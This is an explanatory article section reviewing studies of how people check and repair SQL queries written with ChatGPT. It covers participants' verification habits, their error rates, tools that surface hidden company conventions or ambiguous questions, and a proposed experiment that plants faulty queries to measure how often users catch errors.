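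Each participant had up to four faulty queries to repair, with 20 minutes for each. They could use ChatGPT for three of them and only a search engine for the fourth. ChatGPT ran GPT-5.4 for the first 13 people and GPT-5.5 for the last three. Everyone knew that the original query was wrong, so they had to judge the repair.

The queries were hard. One was supposed to find customers who had visited only petrol stations that list their preferred product. The faulty version used `EXISTS` to look for a visit to such a station, so it also returned customers who had visited one station with the product and five without it. To fix it, the participant had to change the condition from "at least one" to "every", which SQL usually expresses as a double negative (no visited station lacks the product).

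People tested possible repairs in several ways:

- Thirteen ran the query to see whether it worked and whether the output looked right.
- Five ran altered versions to see intermediate results or the effect of one clause.
- Three compared individual rows of the output with the requirements.
- Some compared the rows or row counts from the faulty query with those from the repair.

One participant asked ChatGPT for test cases that would expose a mistake. Another made a small database and ran the faulty query on it to see what went wrong, and two more said they would test their repairs that way if they had time.

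Participants spent a median of 1.3 minutes checking a repair, compared with 5.5 minutes understanding the question and the faulty query. On three tasks, the participant finished without checking the repair. The 1.3 minutes understates the total effort, since someone who has just spent several minutes on a query needs less time to judge a change to it. But in eight attempts, ChatGPT suggested a repair before the participant had worked one out, and the participant went straight to checking it.

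Participants used at least some of ChatGPT's code in 29 of the 43 tasks where they had access to the model. Graduate students did so in 13 of 14 tasks, professionals in 11 of 15 and undergraduates in 5 of 14. Several undergraduates wanted to learn from the exercise and asked for hints instead of answers. Years of SQL experience made little difference to how often people used the model's code.

| | With ChatGPT | Search engine only |
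|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 43 | 16 |
| Finished | 32 | 5 |
| Finished with a correct query | 23 | 1 |

Participants declared 32 repairs with ChatGPT finished, but nine of them were wrong (28%, exact 95% interval 14% to 47%). Their median rating of trust in ChatGPT's answers was 6 out of 7. Only 14 of 24 responses to a question testing their understanding of the query were right, so some participants probably submitted repairs they did not fully understand.

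Judging by the table, ChatGPT seems to have helped a lot, but Sullivan and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because each person did only one task without it. They also don't report whether the nine wrong repairs contained the model's code. Someone may have rejected a good suggestion and submitted their own mistake. The results therefore give no false-acceptance rate, as in the study by Ipeirotis and Zheng.

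Given the requirements and the faulty query, GPT-5.4 working alone repaired each of the four queries in at least nine of ten runs. People using ChatGPT ended with a correct query in only 23 of 43 attempts (53%), partly because they rarely gave it the whole problem. Of the 60 prompts that involved SQL, 33 included neither the requirements nor the schema, and only five included both along with the full query. Without the requirements, the model could explain the SQL but had to guess its intended purpose.

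GPT-5.5 solved three of the four tasks every time and never solved the fourth. Its answer to that task seems to have used a different definition of "consecutive months" from the researchers' own query, which served as the reference. A participant who accepted that answer might have been marked wrong for a defensible query.

Some participants deliberately kept information from the model. One withheld the requirements so that they would not influence how ChatGPT interpreted the query. This gives the person a separate reading of the SQL to compare with the request. Another preferred to use ChatGPT to help them think, because if it just gave a solution and called it correct, "I cannot verify it". By contrast, a professional said that when busy at work, they would probably paste in the query and let the model find the mistake. On these tasks, that would often have worked better than what participants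 did, but it leaves nobody checking the model's answer for errors.

### Mistakes that reading the SQL cannot reveal

Other recent studies of people working with generated SQL also don't report how many errors those people missed. In *Cerebra*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that users struggle to check a model's SQL because they can't tell whether it applied unwritten knowledge, such as a company's conventions. For example, if a company always leaves cancelled orders out of its reports, a query that doesn't filter them out looks complete to anyone who doesn't know the rule.

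Cerebra searches a company's old SQL scripts for such rules and shows them in a tree beside the new query. A study with 16 people found that it gave better support for writing customised SQL. This approach could also help reviewers, provided the old scripts followed the rule and the rule still applies.

Users may also fail to notice that their question is ambiguous. In the *PleaSQLarify* study, four of the 12 participants said they had not realised this until the tool showed them other interpretations. One of them wondered whether a request for films "lasting two hours" meant exactly two hours or longer. Five participants found an interpretation they considered more useful than their original one. Someone who sees only one query would probably miss such alternatives, because a query that matches their first reading of the question looks right.

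### Planting wrong queries in a working tool

Ipeirotis and Zheng propose measuring how many errors people catch while they work by having the tool sometimes deliberately show a query that runs but returns a wrong result. Researchers would count how often users catch the error before submitting, and would record the model's first query, every edit, every new attempt and every chat message. They could use the same method to test whether people catch more errors when the tool shows the SQL than when it hides it, and what happens when users cannot read SQL at all.

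The researchers would need a rule for what counts as catching an error. A user who submits the planted query unchanged has clearly accepted it. But a user who renames a column has edited the query without noticing the mistake, and one who gives up may have noticed it. The researchers would have to log edits that change the result separately from those that don't, and they could ask people who gave up why. They should also track correct queries, since a user who keeps replacing them is making false rejections.

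Comparing the tool with writing SQL by hand would be harder, because people who write their own queries have no generated query to check. A study could give two groups the same faulty query and tell one group that a model wrote it and the other that a colleague did. This would show whether people trust a model's SQL more than a colleague's, but not whether they catch their own mistakes more often than a model's.

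Planted errors should be rare enough that people keep their normal habits, so the experiment needs many participants. Measuring a detection rate of around 40% to within 10 points takes 92 verdicts on planted errors. If three of each person's 12 tasks had a planted error, that would require at least 31 people.

In a real company, an incorrect query planted to test whether users catch errors could put a wrong figure in someone's report. The tool would have to warn users as soon as they accepted the query, before they could use the result. Each warning would also remind them that the tool can be wrong, so they would probably catch a larger share of later errors than colleagues who were never warned.
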